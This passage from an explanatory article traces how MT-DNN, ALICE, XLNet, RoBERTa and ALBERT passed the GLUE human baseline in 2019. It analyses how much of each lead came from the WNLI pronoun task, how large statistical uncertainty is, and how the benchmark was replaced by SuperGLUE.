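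MT-DNN gained in a similar way from ranking on QNLI. GLUE allowed this, but its organisers banned systems that "share information across separate test examples" from the successor benchmark, *SuperGLUE*. Kocijan's 2019 method would satisfy that rule, because it takes the rival nouns from the sentence itself.

The model chooses one candidate per sentence, so a wrong choice produces two wrong answers, one for accepting a false candidate and one for rejecting the true one. The test set has 51 pairs with the answer "entailment". If each comes from a different sentence, the single model's 24 wrong answers correspond to 12 misread sentences, so it found the right noun in 39 of 51, or 76%. That is very close to its 75.1 on the original Winograd sentences. By the same calculation, the vote of six found the right noun in 43 sentences, or 84%. Its WNLI score of 89.0 is higher because it also gets credit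 for rejecting the remaining wrong nouns.

It is doubtful that the model did this with common sense, which the challenge's designers had expected a successful program to use. Kocijan and colleagues tested their 2019 model on sentences in which swapping the two parties also changes the right answer. It changed its answer correctly only 55% of the time. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the designers in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding. In 2022 the designers, writing with Kocijan, agreed that solving such sentences does not prove common sense. The hybrid model's 89.0 is good evidence that it could resolve pronouns in short, carefully written sentences, but weak evidence of any broader ability.

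### How the half-point lead came about

*StructBERT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2019) lists an earlier MT-DNN ensemble that scored 84.2 without the new WNLI method. The table compares that ensemble with the June ensemble, whose full results appear in *FreeLB*, and with the crowdworkers. For tasks with two metrics, the table gives the average. The last column divides the June ensemble's lead on each task by nine to give the lead's effect on the GLUE score.

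| Task | Earlier ensemble | June ensemble | Human | June lead over humans | Effect on GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 65.4 | 68.4 | 66.4 | +2.0 | +0.22 |
| SST-2 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 97.8 | −1.3 | −0.14 |
| MRPC | 90.85 | 91.5 | 83.55 | +7.95 | +0.88 |
| STS-B | 89.3 | 90.9 | 92.65 | −1.75 | −0.19 |
| QQP | 81.8 | 81.8 | 69.95 | +11.85 | +1.32 |
| MNLI | 87.65 | 87.65 | 92.4 | −4.75 | −0.53 |
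| QNLI | 96.0 | 96.0 | 91.2 (old version) | +4.8 | +0.53 |
| RTE | 85.7 | 86.3 | 93.6 | −7.3 | −0.81 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 89.0 | 95.9 | −6.9 | −0.77 |
| Average | 84.26 | 87.56 | 87.05 | +0.51 | +0.51 |

The number of correct answers on WNLI rose from 95 to 130, which added 23.9/9 = 2.66 points to the GLUE score. This gain alone would have brought the earlier ensemble to 86.9, just short of the crowdworkers' score. Gains on CoLA, STS-B, MRPC and RTE, all tasks with few training examples, added another 0.65 points, and the CoLA gain alone would have closed the remaining gap. The results on the other four tasks are identical to the last decimal, so Microsoft probably submitted the same answers for them as before.

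One WNLI question is worth 100/(146 × 9) = 0.076 points of GLUE score, so MT-DNN's lead of 0.51 equals 6.7 questions. With six fewer correct WNLI answers, it would still have led the human score, 87.11 to 87.05, but with seven fewer it would have fallen behind. The single hybrid model got eight fewer right and would have scored 86.96 overall. MT-DNN therefore passed the human score that day only because of the vote over six stages of training. If mistakes come in pairs, the vote corrected a net four sentences, and four more misread sentences would have erased the lead.

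MT-DNN passed the human score when it did because of WNLI, yet the crowdworkers still did better on that task and four others. MT-DNN led on the remaining four, and most of its advantage came from the two paraphrase tasks, QQP and MRPC. Without QQP, the crowdworkers would lead by 89.2 to 88.3. They would lead by 0.4 points without MRPC, and the scores would be nearly tied without QNLI. Leaving out WNLI would instead widen MT-DNN's lead to 1.4 points. The ranking depends heavily on which tasks GLUE's creators happened to include. It also depends on who the humans were, since the linguistics students' higher score on CoLA would have erased the lead.

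### How much of the lead could be chance

The WNLI test questions are a small sample of all the pronoun questions that experts might have written. A different 146 would have given a somewhat different score. For a system that answers 89% of such questions correctly, the standard error, a measure of the typical size of such chance differences, is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 146) = 0.026,

or 2.6 points. Divided by nine, that is 0.3 points of GLUE score, more than half of MT-DNN's lead, from a single task. The formula treats the 146 questions as independent. If the test really consists of 51 sentences, each costing two questions when the system misreads it, the error is about 3.6 points on WNLI and 0.4 on the GLUE score.

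In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated the smallest true difference between two systems that a standard significance test would detect at least 80% of the time on GLUE's test sets. On WNLI it was 5.3 points, or about eight questions, compared with the best system of May 2020, which scored 94.5. On QQP, which has by far the largest test set, it was 0.11 points. They concluded that WNLI, MRPC and SST-2 had become too small to measure further progress reliably.

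The human score is uncertain as well, because Nangia and Bowman's workers answered only 500 questions for most tasks. The standard error is 0.7 points on SST-2, 1.1 on RTE and 1.3 on QNLI. It is roughly three points on CoLA, because the Matthews correlation varies more than accuracy in a sample of this size. WNLI adds almost no uncertainty, since the workers answered nearly the whole test set. Across all nine tasks, the standard error of the human GLUE score is roughly half a point, as large as MT-DNN's lead. If the workers had answered every test question, their average could easily have been above 87.6.

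MT-DNN still scored 87.6 on the leaderboard, where the test questions and the published human score were fixed. But its half-point lead is too small to show that it was better than the crowdworkers, even on these nine kinds of task. The differences on individual tasks are much more certain. The crowdworkers' lead of 7.3 points on RTE and MT-DNN's lead of almost 12 on QQP are both several times larger than chance would explain, although the QQP result may be due more to the labels than to skill in recognising paraphrases.

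## Alibaba's ALICE and the systems that followed in summer 2019

On 1 April 2019, ALICE was second on the GLUE leaderboard with 83.3, just behind the distilled MT-DNN. Alibaba had not published a description of it, and Liu and colleagues did not know whether it was a single model or an ensemble. On 21 May, Alibaba's researchers submitted a paper explaining that ALICE was StructBERT, a version of BERT with two new pre-training tasks. By then it led the leaderboard. An ensemble scored 84.5 and a single model 83.9.

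### Learning the order of words and sentences

StructBERT has the same design and size as BERT and was trained on the same books and Wikipedia articles. Wei Wang and colleagues changed only what the model is trained to predict, because they thought BERT's pre-training made too little use of the order of words and sentences.

The first new task is to restore the order of shuffled words. After blanking out words as in BERT, the program picks 5% of the three-word sequences in the text and shuffles each one. "She poured hot tea into the cup" might become "She poured into hot tea the cup". For each of the three positions, the model predicts the word that originally stood there. The loss for this task counts as much as the loss for the blanks. This task is easier than filling in blanks, since the model is given all three words and only has to put them in order.

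The second task replaces BERT's task of predicting whether one passage follows another. BERT does this correctly 97% to 98% of the time, so further training on it adds little. StructBERT instead predicts whether the second passage comes after the first, comes before it, or belongs to a different document, with each answer correct for a third of the examples. A shared topic is enough to rule out a different document, but not to determine the order of the passages.

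*ALBERT* (2019), a Google paper on a smaller variant of BERT, supports this reasoning. A model trained on BERT's original question identified the order of two passages correctly only 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on passage order instead raised the average score on five language tests from 79.2 to 80.1.

Wei Wang and colleagues measured the effect of each task by leaving out one at a time. They used the smaller "base" model and averaged eight runs. The table shows F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the rest.

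| Version | CoLA | SST-2 | MNLI | QQP | SNLI | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StructBERT | 85.8 | 92.9 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Without word order | 81.7 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 90.3 |
| Without sentence order | 84.9 | 92.9 | 84.1 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 89.1 |
| BERT | 80.9 | 92.7 | 84.1 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 88.5 |

Training on word order helps most on CoLA, the grammar task, where it adds 4.1 points. Training on sentence order adds 1.3 points on MNLI and 1.5 on SQuAD, both of which require relating two texts. Neither helps much on SST-2, the sentiment task.

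### Where ALICE's points came from

For ALICE, Alibaba's researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of StructBERT for each task. For RTE, MRPC and STS-B, they first trained the copy on MNLI, a method that Phang and colleagues had introduced in 2018. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) lists ALICE among the "multi-task ensembles", a term that fits MT-DNN but not ALICE.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of what each step contributed:

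| System | GLUE score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5 | |
| BERT with extra training on a related task (Phang and colleagues) | 82.0 | 1.5 |
| StructBERT, single model | 83.9 | 1.9 |
| StructBERT, ensemble, May | 84.5 | 0.6 |
| ALICE, June | 86.3 | 1.8 |

The new pre-training tasks may not account for all of the 1.9 points. StructBERT gained 3.0 points on QNLI, where it scored 95.7. RoBERTa, a much stronger model, scored only 94.7 on the development set when it classified each sentence separately. ALICE may therefore have ranked candidate sentences as MT-DNN did, although Alibaba doesn't mention this in its description of the fine-tuning. More than half of the ensemble's gain came from CoLA.

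### Why ALICE stayed below the human score in June

Microsoft's June announcement gave the runner-up's score, 86.3, but not its name. The leaderboard results that Yang and colleagues copied on 19 June show that the runner-up was ALICE. Their table is easy to misread because it gives only one metric each for MRPC, STS-B and QQP. Averaging the printed figures gives 87.4, above the human score of 87.1, but including both metrics for those three tasks gives 86.3. *RoBERTa* still lists that total for ALICE on 25 July.

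Nearly all of ALICE's improvement between May and June came from WNLI, where its correct answers rose from 95 to 118 out of 146, or from 65.1% to 80.8%. Its results on the other eight tasks each changed by less than half a point. In May, Alibaba's researchers had left WNLI out when they counted their best results, citing problems with the dataset.

With MT-DNN's 130 correct answers, or 89.0, ALICE would have reached

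86.3 + (89.0 − 80.8) / 9 = 87.2,

just above the crowdworkers. Without WNLI, ALICE averaged 87.0, compared with 87.4 for MT-DNN and 85.9 for the crowdworkers. So the two systems were close on everything else, and twelve pronoun questions kept ALICE from passing the human score that month.

In June 2019, Alibaba announced that it had beaten the human score on Microsoft's MS MARCO, a different test from GLUE. *Alibaba AI Beats Humans in Reading-Comprehension Test*, on the company's news site Alizila, reports a score of 0.54 on 20 June, against a human score of 0.539. MS MARCO systems answer real search queries, such as "how many carbohydrates in asparagus", and the score measures how closely their wording matches answers written by people. This result is easy to confuse with Alibaba's GLUE result because Tech Monitor, in its report on MS MARCO, mentioned that Alibaba's BERT model was also in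 the top three on GLUE.

ALICE probably passed GLUE's human score in the second half of September. *ALBERT* lists it at 87.0 on 16 September, just below the human score, with five other systems above it. (ALICE's task results in that list average only about 86.4, so the 87.0 may belong to a different entry.) Alibaba had rebuilt ALICE on RoBERTa by 27 September, the date of a revised StructBERT paper. According to Wei Wang and colleagues, the new version scored 89.0, higher than any published model when they submitted it. ALBERT had already reached 89.4 on the leaderboard, but its paper was not yet out.

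### XLNet and RoBERTa

MT-DNN kept first place for less than two weeks. By 19 June, XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had passed it with a score of 88.4. XLNet predicts words in random order instead of filling in blanks. The words keep their places in the sentence, but the model may have to predict the fifth word first and then the second, using whatever it has already covered. Over many random orders, it learns to use the words on both sides of the one it is predicting.

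Yang and colleagues explain the advantage with the sentence "New York is a city". Suppose that both models have to predict "New" and "York" from the rest. BERT predicts them independently, so training raises

log P(New | is a city) + log P(York | is a city).

XLNet can use the first word when it predicts the second:

log P(New | is a city) + log P(York | New, is a city).

XLNet also trained on 33 billion word pieces of text, compared with about 4 billion in the books and Wikipedia articles that BERT used.

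RoBERTa, which scored 88.5 in July, showed how much BERT could improve without a new way of predicting words. Facebook's researchers still trained the model to fill in blanked-out words, but chose new blanks each time it saw a passage. They dropped BERT's other task, judging whether one passage follows another, because it brought no benefit in their tests. They also used larger batches, more text and longer training. The table gives results on the development sets, and the number of passages is the batch size times the number of training steps.

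| Model | Text | Passages processed | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | books and Wikipedia | 256 million | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| XLNet | books and Wikipedia | 256 million | 88.4 | 94.4 |
| XLNet | about ten times as much | 1 billion | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | books and Wikipedia | 800 million | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 800 million | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 2.4 billion | 90.0 | 96.1 |
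| RoBERTa | ten times as much | 4 billion | 90.2 | 96.4 |

RoBERTa's largest gain on MNLI, 2.4 points over BERT, came with the original text. Better settings do not explain all of that gain, because this version of RoBERTa also processed three times as many passages as BERT. Using ten times as much text with the same amount of training added only 0.3 points, and training five times longer on the larger collection added another 0.9.

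The RoBERTa researchers concluded that XLNet's new objective might matter less than "mundane details" such as the amount of data and training time. Their results show that BERT's objective can do equally well with enough training. XLNet's approach may still help, since XLNet beat BERT by 1.8 points on MNLI when both were trained on the same text and the same number of passages. The table has no result for RoBERTa with that little training, which would be needed to settle the question.

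### How much the new leaders owed to WNLI

XLNet and RoBERTa both used Kocijan's method of training on WNLI, and both ranked candidate sentences on QNLI. Adv-RoBERTa is a RoBERTa model fine-tuned with small, deliberate changes to its input. The last column below shows what each system would have scored if it had given only the constant answer on WNLI.

| System | GLUE score | WNLI | GLUE score with 65.1 on WNLI |
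|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE, June | 86.3 | 80.8 | 84.5 |
| MT-DNN, June | 87.6 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| XLNet | 88.4 | 90.4 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa | 88.5 | 89.0 | 85.8 |
| Adv-RoBERTa | 88.8 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| ALBERT | 89.4 | 91.8 | 86.4 |

None of these systems would have passed 87.1 without progress on WNLI, but most of the progress since BERT came from the other eight tasks. They contributed 5.9 points of ALBERT's 8.9-point lead over BERT, and WNLI contributed 3.0. Better pre-training is the most likely reason for the steady rise in the last column, since the later systems used similar methods for the individual tasks.

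Ranking on QNLI added less. RoBERTa scored 98.9 on the test set with ranking and 94.7 on the development set without it, a difference of about half a point on the overall GLUE score. The effect of ensembling is harder to estimate because RoBERTa and ALBERT were submitted to the leaderboard only as ensembles, with five to seven models per task for RoBERTa and six to seventeen for ALBERT. The closest guide is ALICE's gain of 0.6 points from ensembling.

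### SuperGLUE and the diagnostic set

GLUE's creators began replacing the benchmark before any system passed the human score. They published the first version of *SuperGLUE* on 2 May 2019, when the best GLUE score was 83.8, because they already saw little room for improvement. After XLNet's result, they wrote in the final version that GLUE was "no longer a suitable metric" for progress towards general language understanding.

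SuperGLUE has eight tasks. It keeps RTE and the Winograd sentences from GLUE and adds others, such as answering questions about a paragraph and choosing the more likely cause of an event. The creators received about 30 proposals from other researchers and tested the suitable ones on people and BERT. They rejected tasks that people could not do without long training and tasks that BERT already did well. On the final selection, people scored 89.8 and the best BERT system scored 71.5. This gap is partly a result of how they chose the tasks, so it does not measure how far BERT was behind people at language in general.

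Experts wrote the sentence pairs in GLUE's diagnostic set to test particular features of language, such as negation, and labelled each pair as entailment, contradiction or neither. Systems label the pairs with the classifier they trained for MNLI, and the result does not count towards the GLUE score. People scored 0.80 and the best model scored 0.42 on a three-class version of the Matthews correlation.

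Models had improved on double negation but were near or below chance on some other features. One was "downward monotonicity", where a general statement entails a more specific one. For example, if nobody bought a car, then nobody bought a red car. In most sentences, the specific statement entails the general one, so if somebody bought a red car, then somebody bought a car. A model that has learned only this usual direction will consistently get downward monotonicity wrong, which could explain scores below chance.

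The figure of 0.42, often relevant to discussions of the human score, already appears in the version of 2 May, so it describes a system from before any had passed that score. ALICE had 0.44 later that month. *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* gives results for two later leaders, Google's T5 and a new MT-DNN with a more stable form of fine-tuning. T5 scored 89.7 on GLUE and 0.53 on the diagnostic set, and the new MT-DNN scored 89.9 and 0.50. Both were well above the human score on GLUE but far below people on the diagnostic set.

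### Later leaders

The SuperGLUE paper predicted that the remaining gaps on RTE and the Winograd sentences (WNLI) would be hard to close. In July 2019, the best systems trailed the crowdworkers by 7.3 points on RTE and 5.5 on WNLI. By December, T5 had reached 92.5 on RTE, 1.1 points below the crowdworkers, and the new MT-DNN had reached 94.5 on WNLI, 1.4 points below them. The new MT-DNN had 356 million parameters and T5 had 11 billion, but T5's larger size gave it no advantage in the overall GLUE score.

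That same month, the Chinese company Baidu took first place with ERNIE, which scored 90.1. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, about twenty months after the benchmark was announced. The GLUE record continued to rise slowly, and on 1 January 2022 the leader was Vega v1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a score of 91.3.
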